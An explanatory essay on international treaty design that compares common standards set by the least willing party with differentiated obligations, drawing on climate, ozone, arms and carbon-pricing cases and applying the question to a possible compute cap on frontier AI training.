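# Unequal treaty duties as an alternative to a common standard set by the least willing party

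## How the least willing party sets a common standard, and what unequal duties are

Most treaties bind only the states that agree to them, and many set one standard for every state that joins. This gives reluctant governments a good deal of power, because they can withhold their consent until the standard is weak enough for them. One way around this is to use differentiated obligations, which are treaty duties that differ between parties in level, timing, kind or attached assistance. Governments have written them into agreements on air pollution, the ozone layer, climate change, trade, battleships and nuclear weapons.

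The same choice now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, models an agreement between the NATO countries and China as one upper limit on the computing power used to train an AI system, which is a common standard. The two sides could instead agree to different limits, or one side could accept a limit while the other promises something else.

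### The law of the least ambitious program

In a 1980 study of fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal argued that reluctant parties limit cooperation in general. If a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they consider it only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...". This is called the law of the least ambitious program. Klaus Naumann, a German general who once chaired NATO's military committee, put the idea more simply, saying that the slowest ship sets the pace of the convoy.

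*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) argues that the law has a narrower reach than people often suppose, partly because of its assumptions. Underdal assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it would apply to. He also assumes that states are rational, meaning that they judge a proposal by the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own payoff, not what the others get. He offered these as useful simplifications, without claiming that they were true of states. The last assumption matters most for rivals, because a government that would turn down a benefit if its opponent stood to gain more does not fit the model.

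Suppose three states are negotiating a single percentage cut in emissions. State A would accept any common cut up to 50%, B up to 30% and C up to 10%, and each prefers no treaty to a larger cut. B and C would reject a 40% cut, and C would also reject a 20% cut, so all three would accept a common cut only if it were 10% or less. In general, if each state *i* accepts a common standard *s* only up to a maximum *m*ᵢ, then a unanimous agreement needs *s* to be no higher than the smallest *m*ᵢ. A and B can still make larger cuts voluntarily, but the treaty will not require them to.

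Both of the law's conditions can fail. One is that every party must agree, but in 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, hold a veto in practice. If A and B can make a worthwhile agreement alone, they can settle on 30% and leave C outside. Which states are pivotal depends on the case, and a large state is not always pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force although the United States had repudiated it.

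The other condition, that parties judge the measure only on its merits, excludes side payments, which are money, technology or concessions on other issues given to a party in return for its agreement. Underdal accepted that side payments, arguments and political pressure sometimes move a reluctant state. In the 1980s the members of the European Community negotiated a directive on large combustion plants under a unanimity rule, with Britain as the least ambitious member. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then gave way. This outcome is strictly consistent with the law, because the governments were no longer weighing the directive only on its merits. But it suggests that the law describes a starting position from which skilled negotiators can move.

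The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. A state may have a favourite level of regulation and a higher level that it would still prefer to no deal, and the law predicts much weaker regulation if the favourite decides the outcome. Hovi and Sprinz imagine a two-member body in which both members prefer either of two reforms, one ambitious and one modest, to the status quo. If they vote on the ambitious reform first, the reluctant member vetoes it, knowing that the keen member will then accept the modest one. If they vote on the modest reform first, the keen member can veto it, and the reluctant member then accepts the ambitious one. The example assumes that neither can make a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under unanimity, then, the result can be no more ambitious than the least willing party will tolerate, and bargaining decides how far below that limit it falls.

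The law also fits the making of a rule better than its repeal. Where an existing rule stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, the party that likes the rule most can keep it in place. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and once they were in place, any permanent member could block their removal. A state with a light duty can likewise refuse to give it up.

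Environmental agreements rely on unanimity or consensus more often in practice than in their texts. Hovi and Sprinz reprint counts from the International Regimes Database, for which specialists coded how these agreements work. Unanimity or consensus (adoption without a formal objection) makes up 47% of the decision rules in the treaty texts but 79% of those the coders found in use. Qualified majorities fall from 22% of the rules in the texts to 8% of those in use. It seems that states often choose not to outvote a laggard even where the text would let them. The convention on the ozone layer, for instance, allows a three-fourths vote on amendments only after efforts at consensus have failed.

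I would be wary of reading 79% as a share of treaties.

The figure counts coded rules, 1,291 of them for practice, and several rules can apply to one stage of one agreement. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro, 2013) uses the same database and describes 172 coded observations from 23 environmental regimes. The coding periods it lists as examples end in 1998, so the counts are old and cover only environmental regimes. No survey is needed for a treaty between two states, because either state can refuse.

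### Why unequal duties change the problem

"Least ambitious" means something only if one can rank proposals by ambition. Hovi and Sprinz consider two ways to do this. One measures how far a proposal departs from the status quo, in any direction. The other, which they adopt, measures how much cooperation it involves: more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more authority for an international body. They admit that ranking can be hard in practice, for example when one proposal covers more issues and another regulates fewer issues more strictly. They conclude that the law needs a single dimension of ambition, if necessary an index that adds up scores on several dimensions.

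A common percentage cut fits this picture, and so does one cap on training compute (the processing power used to train a system). Unequal duties fit it badly, because the three states in the example above would be choosing a list of three numbers, one for each state, and there may be no agreed way to rank such lists by ambition. If the states are the same size, a treaty with cuts of 50%, 30% and 10% has the same average cut, 30%, as one with cuts of 35%, 35% and 20%. But A would have to cut more under the first treaty, and C would have to cut more under the second, so they would disagree about which is more demanding.

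The negotiation then more closely resembles the situation in George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, which Hovi and Sprinz discuss alongside Underdal's law. Tsebelis places each actor's preferred outcome in a space with two or more dimensions and asks whether there is a point that every actor prefers to the status quo. He does not assume that the lowest position will prevail.

The three states may not agree to cuts of 50%, 30% and 10%, each at its own maximum, even though this would triple the average cut. A was willing to cut by 50% if B and C did the same. When C cuts by only 10%, A bears the same cost for a smaller improvement in air quality, which lowers what A will accept even if it feels no resentment. A might now agree to only 35%, which is still better than 10%, or it might leave the talks. Every pivotal party keeps its veto, but the veto now covers the whole list of duties, and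 the party most likely to use it may now be one with a heavy duty. Rajamani (2013) observed in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law* that duties tailored to national circumstances help to bring every state in, but that favours to some can put off the states that do not get them.

### The forms that unequal duties take

The simplest unequal duties are of the same kind but set at different levels. Under a 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants, almost all the signatories agreed to cut emissions by 30% from 1988 levels, while Hungary and Bulgaria promised only to hold theirs steady (Stone 2004, *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*). The gap was much wider under the European directive on combustion plants, which required Belgium, Germany, France and the Netherlands to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 70% from 1980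 levels by 2003 but let Portugal increase its emissions by 79% over the same period.

A treaty can give countries different deadlines for meeting the same requirement. The amended Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing chlorofluorocarbons in 1996. Developing countries with low consumption per head had until 2010.

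In other treaties the parties owe different kinds of duty, which cannot be compared in a common unit. The usual example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and states with nuclear weapons agree not to pass them on.

Another kind of unequal duty is assistance, in which some parties pay or share technology so that others can comply. French and Rajamani trace the combination of lighter commitments with financial and technological support to the 1990 London Amendments to the Montreal Protocol. The 1992 UN climate convention links commitments and support more closely. Under it, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on the money and technology they receive, so one side's duty to assist is close to a condition of the other's duty to comply.

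Arms treaties often aim for parity, which means the same final limits for each side, so a side that starts with more weapons has to make larger cuts. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required both sides to reach zero, so the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles than the United States.

Finally, states can choose their own commitments, as they do under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Two years before that agreement was concluded, Rajamani described this approach to its negotiators as one end of a range. At the other, prescriptive end, the treaty sorts countries into categories and assigns commitments to each category, as Kyoto's country lists did. At the Paris end, there are no categories and each party writes its own commitment. She also described two mixtures. In one, countries belong to fixed groups but still select their own commitments. In the other, the treaty offers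 a menu of commitment types, and any country can pick the one it thinks suits it.

A treaty can combine these forms, as the Montreal Protocol does with later deadlines and assistance. The lighter duty does not always go to the poorer or weaker party. Stone cites the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000.

A treaty can also differentiate between parties without setting different numbers for them. Castro reports that the legal scholar Daniel Magraw distinguishes explicit differences from implicit ones, where the text is the same for everyone but its application depends on a state's resources or technical ability. Under the biodiversity convention, for example, each party is to act "as far as possible and as appropriate". Stone would also count a treaty as differentiated if all parties sign the same standard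 but share an understanding that one of them won't really be held to it, though he concedes that others may disagree. If he is right, many treaties that look uniform are in fact differentiated.

### Equal words, equal burdens and equal outcomes

International law traditionally starts from formal equality, with the same words applying to every party. A 1970 UN declaration says that states have "equal rights and duties" whatever their economic, social or political differences. Cullet describes differential treatment as helping to rebalance inequalities between states that are formally equal but differ greatly in size, power and natural resources.

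But the same duty can require very different things of different states. Stone gives the example of the 1985 sulphur protocol, whose parties all undertook to cut emissions or cross-border flows by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The tonnage and effort needed to meet that target could vary a great deal from one country to the next.

Suppose one state emits 100 units and can cut them at a cost of 1 per unit. Another emits 60 and has already made its cheap improvements, so each further unit costs 3 to cut. Together they want to cut 48 units, and they can divide the cuts in several ways.

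| Rule | Cuts (first state, second state) | Costs | Emissions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage (30%) | 30, 18 | 30, 54 | 70, 42 |
| Same cost | 36, 12 | 36, 36 | 64, 48 |
| Same ceiling | 44, 4 | 44, 12 | 56, 56 |

The atmosphere benefits equally from the cuts in each row. Under the uniform percentage, the second state pays nearly twice as much as the first and still ends up with the lower allowance. Equal burdens require a 36% cut from the first state and a 20% cut from the second. Equal outcomes require the first state to cut eleven times as much as the second.

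A drafter could word any of the three rules identically for both parties: cut by 30%, spend 36, or emit no more than 56. Requiring formal equality therefore does not settle which rule to use. Stone concludes that the line between differentiating and nondifferentiating treaties becomes ambiguous, depending on how one measures equality, and this seems right. A government that insists on "the same rule for everyone" has not yet specified which of these rules it wants.

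Burdens are harder to measure than ceilings. The second state's 36 might be a far larger share of its income, and governments have an incentive to exaggerate their costs. Even so, the International Court of Justice referred to a need to distribute burdens equitably in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Rajamani (2026) notes in *Untangling the Gordian knot* that neither "distribute" nor "burdens" appears in the climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement.

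A single cap on training compute raises the same difficulty. It would set the same limit for every developer, but it would greatly restrict a developer about to exceed it and barely affect one far below it. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead comes with larger training runs, the cap would restrict the American side first.

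## The case for one standard that binds every party equally

Defenders of a common standard can accept most of Underdal's law without its usual pessimism. Even if the least willing state sets the standard, it may want far more restraint from a rule that binds everyone than it would choose for itself alone. Economists who favour a common carbon price have developed this argument furthest. They propose that every country charge emitters at least an agreed minimum for each ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture of the two, and keep the revenue. This minimum is a uniform floor that applies to every party and that any party may exceed.

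Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, explain the idea with a game. Ten players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the money in the pot and shares it out equally, so a player who puts in a dollar gets back only 20 cents of it. If all players must pay exactly what they pledged, selfish players pledge nothing and end with the $10 they started with. If everyone instead pays only the lowest pledge, pledging $10 is safe, because nobody pays if another player pledges nothing. If everybody pledges $10, everybody ends with $20. Selfish players should therefore pledge everything they have, even though the least willing player decides what all ten pay, as in Underdal's law.

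A common treaty standard works like a speed limit. If drivers chose their own limits, they would drive as fast as they liked, and enforcing those limits would not slow them down. But the same drivers will accept a common limit below the speed most of them would choose, because it slows down everyone else too. MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) summarize this principle in the subtitle of *Price carbon*, "I will if you will".

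### Two equal states

A small model shows the same thing for a choice that isn't all or nothing. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two states choose amounts of restraint, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and state *i* receives

*b*ᵢ(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*ᵢ²/2.

The first term is the benefit from both states' restraint, where *b*ᵢ is how much state *i* values each unit. The second is the cost of the state's own restraint, which rises faster the more the state restrains itself. Let *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1.

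If each state decides alone, an extra unit of restraint brings it a benefit of 1 and a burden of about *q*ᵢ, so it stops at *q*ᵢ = 1. Each state then gets 2 − 1/2 = 1.5.

Under a common standard *s*, each state gets 2*s* − *s*²/2. An extra unit is now worth 2 to each state, because the other has to match it, so both prefer *s* = 2. Each then gets 4 − 2 = 2. Even the least willing party's favourite standard is therefore twice what it would do alone. Both would also accept a standard somewhat above 2, since any standard between 1 and 3 leaves them better off than no agreement.

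The standard has to be binding. If one state keeps its restraint at 2 while the other slips back to 1, the cheat gets 2.5 and the honest state gets 1, less than either had without a treaty.

Cramton and colleagues reach the same result for ten equal countries. They suppose that a ton of emissions does $5 of damage to each country and so $50 to the world. A selfish country acting alone would price carbon at $5, but if all had to adopt the lowest price that anyone pledged, each would pledge $50.

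Martin Weitzman, in *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, calls this effect a "countervailing force". A government that bargains over its own emissions cap has a selfish reason to ask for a loose one. When it bargains over a price that everyone will pay, it still wants to hold down its own costs, but it also wants the price high enough to make other countries cut their emissions. He had formalized this earlier in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014). If countries voted on a common price, with votes weighted by population, the winning price would be close to the globally efficient one as long as the median person's benefit from cuts was close to the average.

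These results depend on the parties being fairly similar, since a state that values restraint less will prefer a lower common standard. Cramton and colleagues accept that with real countries the lowest pledge might well be zero. Oil exporters lose from a carbon price, some northern countries might not mind being warmer, and poor countries have more urgent problems. Cramton and colleagues therefore drop the lowest-pledge rule for the whole world and apply it only inside a "coalition of the willing". That gives up unanimity, which is one of the conditions of Underdal's law, so their solution does not rely on the common standard alone.

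A state can also stay outside a coalition and benefit from what the members do. The ten players in the game cannot do this, because the referee applies the lowest pledge to all of them. Nor can either of two states, because the agreement ends if one leaves. But this can change if the model above has more identical states and the remaining members choose a new standard whenever one leaves. With three states, each gets 4.5 whether it stays or leaves. With four, a state gets 8 if it stays and 9.5 if it leaves. Cramton and colleagues likewise find that three identical countries are "just on the brink of falling apart", and that in a pair, a country less than half the size of its partner would do better outside. They hope that reciprocity and public pressure will hold a larger group together at first, but think it may later need tariffs on outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus, who contributed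 a chapter to the book, proposes that such a club impose a tariff of about 5% on everything that non-members sell to its members.

For a treaty between two powers of similar size, the problem of outsiders matters less, and the simple model is at its most persuasive.

### One number, and fewer arguments about fairness

Weitzman also argues that *n* countries can agree more easily on one price than on a separate quantity for each. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that bargainers often settle on a focal point, an outcome that stands out as the natural place to meet. A single price could be a focal point because it requires the same effort from every country on the last ton it cuts. Weitzman acknowledges that this argument is "more of a plausible conjecture than a rigorous theorem".

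His main evidence is the Kyoto negotiation. According to Cramton and colleagues, negotiators suggested at least ten formulas for national reductions and could not agree on any. Each government then submitted its own number, ranging from an 8% cut to a 10% increase. This is one case, and governments might also have failed to agree on a price.

Weitzman argues that countries could bargain over a single quantity, the world's total emissions, only after negotiating a formula for dividing it up. Each country would push for a larger share with nothing to restrain it. He expects a "war of words" over who caused the problem, who is rich and what is fair. With a uniform percentage cut, governments would still argue about the year from which to measure it. Equal emissions per person would be a simple rule, but he thinks rich countries would refuse to make the large transfers it would require.

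This is therefore an argument for uniform rules that need no baseline and no list of shares, such as a carbon price or, whatever its other faults, a single cap on training compute.

Cramton and colleagues go further and would rather not start from fairness, which they call "notoriously susceptible to bias". They propose dividing the costs in whatever way does most for the climate. A government could still make the self-serving argument that a lighter burden for itself would strengthen the treaty, but the others would have a test to apply to that claim.

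Their favourite evidence from the field is a grazing rule in the Swiss village of Törbel, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described. No citizen may send more cows to the common pasture than he can feed through the winter. The rule is worded the same for everyone, but it lets a farmer with more hay send more cows. Cramton and colleagues allow for this, saying that a common commitment can take circumstances into account if it does so in the same way for all. On that reading, a formula based on income or past emissions could also count as a common commitment, and their only objection to such formulas is that nobody can agree on one.

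A single standard is also easier to verify. Cooperation tends to last when participants can compare one another's efforts and monitor them reliably, and Cramton and colleagues doubt that this is possible when each country makes a different kind of promise. With a common price, each government can hold the others to the same figure, since a country's average price is, in principle, its carbon revenue divided by its emissions.

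Measuring it would be messier in practice. They concede that a treaty might at first have to credit renewable energy subsidies, and someone would then have to estimate what carbon price would have achieved the same cuts. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, who wrote another chapter of the book, prefer an international system of tradable caps because they think it would be easier to monitor. A common standard makes duties easier to compare, but whether it also makes compliance easier to observe depends on what it regulates.

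### Competitors and the relocation of industry

A different argument has been more influential in domestic politics. If a steelmaker in one country pays for its emissions and its foreign competitor does not, production may move to the competitor's country. The first country would then lose jobs, and the emissions would continue elsewhere. A common charge removes this reason to move.

American senators stressed this point in July 1997, when they debated the coming Kyoto treaty. Their speeches are in the Congressional Record, under *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). Senator Chuck Hagel of Nebraska cited a draft report, commissioned by the Department of Energy, on oil refining, chemicals, paper, steel, aluminium and cement. It had concluded that limits on these industries would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside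 the agreement. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody in the debate knew how large the effect would be. The estimates of total job losses cited that day varied widely: 250,000 in one newspaper article, up to 600,000 a year in one senator's speech, and between 1.25 and 1.5 million according to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The Clinton administration had just given up trying to produce its own estimate.

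The relocation argument is also narrower than people who make it tend to suppose. It supports similar charges only on industries that can move, so two countries could apply the same charge to steel and cement while owing quite different amounts overall.

### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

The debate was about a resolution that Hagel had drafted with Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia. Two years earlier, in Berlin, the parties to the UN climate convention had agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for Annex I, the convention's list of industrialised and former communist countries, but no new commitments for developing countries. There were 129 developing countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea.

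The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that imposed new limits on Annex I countries unless it also imposed "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" on developing countries within the same compliance period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and asked that any treaty sent to the Senate come with an explanation of the laws it would require and a detailed analysis of its costs.

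They gave their reasons in the preamble. They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015, and they called the exemption "environmentally flawed". They also feared that the "disparity of treatment" and the size of the cuts would eliminate American jobs and hurt American trade.

The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so the vote was a clear warning to the administration. Susan Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution covered later agreements as well as Kyoto. In December negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol with no binding targets for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

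Byrd did not understand the vote as a demand for equal duties, though people often cite it that way. He asked on the Senate floor whether the resolution meant identical levels of emissions for all parties, and answered, "Certainly not." He said fair limits should depend on a country's level of development, and the first commitments could be modest and become stricter over time. The text also uses the word "limit," and a country can limit its emissions while they are still growing. Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts, who had discussed the wording with Byrd's staff, believed that even the phrase about the same compliance period left room for a country that lacked money or technology to take two, three, five years or longer to reach a particular goal, provided it had made a binding commitment and was acting on it in good faith.

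The senators also voted for different reasons. Hagel doubted that anyone had shown global warming to be a problem, while Byrd thought the evidence already justified action. Kerry said that some of the resolution's sponsors did not want any treaty at all. A text that suited all of these positions was likely to pass by a wide margin.

Cramton and colleagues interpret the message of the vote as "Make a reciprocal deal we can trust", and they add that 95 professional politicians are unlikely to have misjudged what voters wanted. This seems a fair reading, but reciprocity is a weaker demand than uniformity. The vote is good evidence that the Senate would have rejected a treaty that placed no binding duties on China and India, but it gives little reason to think that senators would have rejected one that gave those countries lighter duties.

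### Unequal burdens and the offer of payment

The usual reply is that uniform rules burden unequal parties unequally, and a common price can do so even more than the rules in the earlier table. At a price of 2, the state with cuts costing 1 per unit would make all 48 units of cuts, while the state with cuts costing 3 would pay its own tax and make none. The cuts would cost 48 in total, compared with 84 under equal percentages, but the first state would bear the whole cost. If that state is also the poorer one, the most efficient uniform rule is the one that costs it the most.

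The advocates agree, and propose to correct it with money. They would keep the price the same for everyone, because different prices waste money and because a member with a lower price would again be free-riding on the rest. A climate fund would then deal with the burdens. In the simplest version of their formula, a country pays in

*G* = *g* × *X* × *P*,

where *P* is the agreed carbon price and *X* is the country's emissions above what it would emit at the world average per person. The remaining term, *g*, is a number that sets how generous the fund is. Take, as an invented example, a country of 100 million people who emit 10 tons each when the world average is 5. Its excess is 500 million tons, so with a price of $30 and *g* at 0.1 it pays $1.5 billion a year. A country of the same size that emits 2 tons per person receives $900 million.

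A receiving country's payment would double if the price doubled, which gives poor countries a reason to vote for a high price. Only countries that charged the agreed price would be paid. If *g* were too high, rich countries would hold the price down to limit their payments, and if it were too low, poor countries would hold it down to limit their costs. Cramton and colleagues would therefore leave the choice of *g* to countries near the world average, which would pay or receive little.

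The payments need not be as large as one might expect from the carbon price. In one of their examples, a price of $30 per ton reduces a country's emissions from 1 billion tons to 800 million. The government collects $24 billion, but that money stays in the country. A payment would have to cover only the cost of the cuts themselves, about $3 billion.

With the fund included, the proposal is no longer fully uniform, because some countries pay assistance and others receive it. Cramton and colleagues describe the price as the countries' common responsibility and the payments as their differentiated responsibilities. The payments also bring back some of the bargaining that a single number was meant to avoid. Weitzman acknowledges that persuading *n* countries to join may take *n* different payments, though he expects the amounts to be smaller than under tradable caps. A legislature that objects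 to lighter duties for its competitors may object just as much to paying them. In the 1997 debate, over a treaty that did not yet have a climate fund, Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky complained that it looked like "a massive foreign aid package paid for with American jobs".

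## The case for duties set by responsibility and capability

Developing countries have generally argued that rich countries should bear a heavier duty because they caused most of the damage and can best afford to deal with it. Senator Ford regarded payments to poorer countries as foreign aid, but on this view they are part of the rich countries' share. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) expresses this view in law. Under it, states share a duty to address a problem but owe different amounts, depending on how much they contributed to the problem and how capable they are of addressing it.

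### Two texts from 1992

The principle first appeared in the Rio Declaration, a set of 27 principles that 178 states adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, according to the United Nations. The declaration is not a treaty. In Principle 7, the states agreed that they had common but differentiated responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". The developed countries also acknowledged their own responsibility, both because of the pressure their societies put on the global environment and because of the technology and money they command.

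The climate convention of the same year is binding, and its wording is more guarded. Under Article 3.1 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, parties should protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries "should take the lead". The article contains nothing about who caused the damage. The preamble does mention that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, but the negotiators deliberately avoided linking this to any responsibility. Rajamani attributes the difference to states being more cautious about binding treaties.

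### Leadership without liability

The United States worked hardest to keep the principle narrow. According to Rajamani, it proposed several amendments to Article 3, with three aims. It wanted to make clear that the convention included the principle "solely to guide the reader", words that still appear in a footnote about the titles of articles. It also wanted discretionary language. Finally, it wanted to confine the principle to this convention, because other states might otherwise claim later that CBDR had become customary law, which binds states even without a treaty because they consistently follow it as law.

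At Rio every other country had agreed not to reopen the declaration, so the Americans put their objections in a written statement. IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, recorded that they rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied American acceptance of "any international obligations or liabilities" or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

The United States could nevertheless accept that rich countries should lead, and it joined the climate convention on those terms. A leader goes first and does more but decides for itself how much more, whereas those harmed by a liable state can demand what it owes them. The remark about developing countries also matters, because a government can agree that the rich should act first and still deny that the poor owe any less. The Senate's 1997 demand for scheduled commitments from developing countries fit that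 position.

Even supporters of unequal duties concede part of the American reading. Cullet, in *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*, accepts that Principle 7 stopped short of imposing legal obligations on rich countries.

### Grounds that point to different countries

CBDR combines at least three grounds for treating states differently: past contribution to the harm, present capability, and the need to develop. The third appears in the convention's preamble as an expectation that developing countries' share of emissions will grow as they meet their social and development needs.

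For many countries, responsibility and capability support the same duties. Developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest states, produced 0.4%. Rajamani, who cites these figures, also compares national income per person, which is $69,117 in Iceland and $688 in South Sudan.

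The grounds can also conflict in practice. In an invented example, three countries with equal populations have to cut 60 units of emissions between them. An old industrial country produced 60% of past emissions and has an income of $14,000 per person. A newly rich country produced 10% and has $38,000 per person. A poor country, now industrialising, produced 30% and has $8,000 per person.

| Basis for dividing the cuts | Old industrial country | Newly rich country | Poor country |
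|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 36 | 6 | 18 |
| Income | 14 | 38 | 8 |
| Income above $8,000 per person | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The last row accounts for the need to develop by excluding the first $8,000 of each person's income. The newly rich country owes 6 units on one basis and 50 on another. Each government can therefore sincerely invoke CBDR to support the division that suits it best.

Basing duties on past emissions also requires choosing when to start counting. About 58% of emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came before 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first assessment. A rule that held states responsible only for what they emitted after that warning would leave out more than half of the total.

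Cullet thinks the division into developed and developing countries has become too crude. China and Malawi are both developing countries, but China is now a major donor to the poorest African states. China and Fiji had the same rank in the UN's Human Development Index in 2015, although Fiji is a small island state that faces rising seas and has contributed very little to them. He would sort countries by environmental and social indicators, such as resilience and vulnerability to environmental problems.

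He also wants duties for individual countries, set by an agreed international framework rather than by each government for itself. He cites the UN budget as a precedent, because the UN itself assesses each member's capacity to pay. The example is encouraging but fairly easy, because it only requires dividing a sum of money by one criterion.

### Two kinds of justice

The case for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) rests on two kinds of justice. Corrective justice requires whoever caused the damage to put it right, so climate duties should follow past emissions. Cullet would allow the same reasoning for natural resources that colonial powers exploited. Distributive justice addresses existing inequality, whatever its cause. Cullet cites a 1966 dissent in which Judge Tanaka of the International Court of Justice called it "not only permitted but required" to treat unequal matters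 differently according to their inequality.

Judges can soften a rule when it would produce an unjust result in a particular case. But the court has refused to consider economic development when it draws boundaries at sea, reasoning that a country's level of development is not permanent. Cullet infers that case-by-case equity cannot deal with long-lasting inequality, and that the rules themselves have to differ between countries.

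Stone asked why, if the rich should give more to the poor, they should do it through an environmental treaty. They could instead increase aid and hold every country to efficient standards, rather than grant some countries a "right to pollute". Cramton and colleagues' carbon price, with its climate fund, is a version of this idea.

Cullet replies that most of the world's countries and people must see international law as legitimate. That is a good reason to address inequality, but it doesn't show that a lighter duty works better than money. Corrective justice provides a stronger reply, since a country that makes up for damage it caused is not redistributing anything. But, as Cullet acknowledges, rich countries had never agreed to an interpretation of CBDR that included history. A more practical reply is that a poor country that accepts aid instead of a lighter duty has to trust that the aid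 will come. Cullet notes that technology transfer, in particular, has long fallen short of what developing countries were promised.

### How Kyoto assigned its targets

The negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol turned CBDR into numerical emission limits. They started from an existing list of countries, Annex I of the climate convention. The list, which was drawn up without a formula, roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, plus former communist states. Rajamani points out that countries had identified themselves as belonging on it. Countries on the convention's shorter list, Annex II, also have to provide money and technology. A country on Annex I alone could therefore have to limit its emissions without paying for others, which suited former communist states with heavy industry and weak economies.

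Each country on the list then received its own emissions limit, set as a percentage of what it emitted in a base year, normally 1990. The Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) reproduces these limits in Annex B.

| Permitted emissions (% of base year) | Parties |
|---|---|
| 92 | European Community and its 15 members, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Monaco, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Switzerland |
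| 93 | United States |
| 94 | Canada, Hungary, Japan, Poland |
| 95 | Croatia |
| 100 | New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine |
| 101 | Norway |
| 108 | Australia |
| 110 | Iceland |

Three rich countries could therefore increase their emissions, while Bulgaria and Romania had to make the same 8% cut as Germany, a pattern that capability cannot explain. Responsibility and capability help to explain which countries had targets, but governments had submitted their own figures, so the size of each target depended a good deal on what its government would offer.

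The limit applied to the five years from 2008 to 2012 taken together. A party's allowance was

5 × base-year emissions × (its percentage ÷ 100).

A country that emitted 100 million tons in 1990 could emit 460 million tons over the five years if its target was 92% of its 1990 level, or 550 million if its target was 110%. If all parties met their targets, their combined emissions would fall at least 5% below the 1990 level.

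The rules on base years allowed further differences between parties. Former communist countries could use a year or period other than 1990, and any party could use 1995 for certain industrial gases. A country where changes in land use had added to emissions in 1990 counted those emissions in its base, which gave it a larger allowance. Countries could also buy allowances from one another, so a party's target determined how much of a reduction it had to pay for more than how much it had to cut at home.

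The members of the European Community redivided their cut among themselves. Article 4 of the protocol allows a group of Annex I countries to pool their targets, as long as their combined emissions stay within their combined allowance. If two countries each emitted 100 units a year in 1990 and each has a target of 92, together they may emit 184. One could emit 110 if the other emitted only 74. The European Commission (2001) proposed a decision under which the Community and its members would meet their commitments jointly and an annex would set each member's emission level.

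The members had to notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms of this agreement when they ratified, but the rest of the world did not have to approve them. The members could not change the terms during the five years. If they missed the joint target, each became responsible for its own level under the internal agreement. A group of countries with close ties could settle its differences among themselves, while outsiders dealt with a single 8% cut.

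Countries outside Annex I received no targets. Under Article 10, all parties were to continue their existing duties "without introducing any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I". These duties included keeping emissions inventories and preparing national programmes to deal with climate change. Annex II countries were to pay the agreed full cost of the inventories and the agreed extra cost of other measures. The clean development mechanism let an Annex I country count emission cuts from projects in developing countries towards its own target.

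Countries with targets also had most of the power over whether the treaty took effect. It needed 55 ratifications, including from Annex I countries that together accounted for at least 55% of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No developing country could block it alone, and an Annex I country could do so only if it produced more than 45% of those emissions. Even the United States turned out not to be pivotal in Underdal's sense.

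### The International Court of Justice in 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, at the UN General Assembly's request. Such opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts take them seriously. The court described the Kyoto Protocol's approach, which set targets for some countries but none for developing ones, as "an application" of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR).

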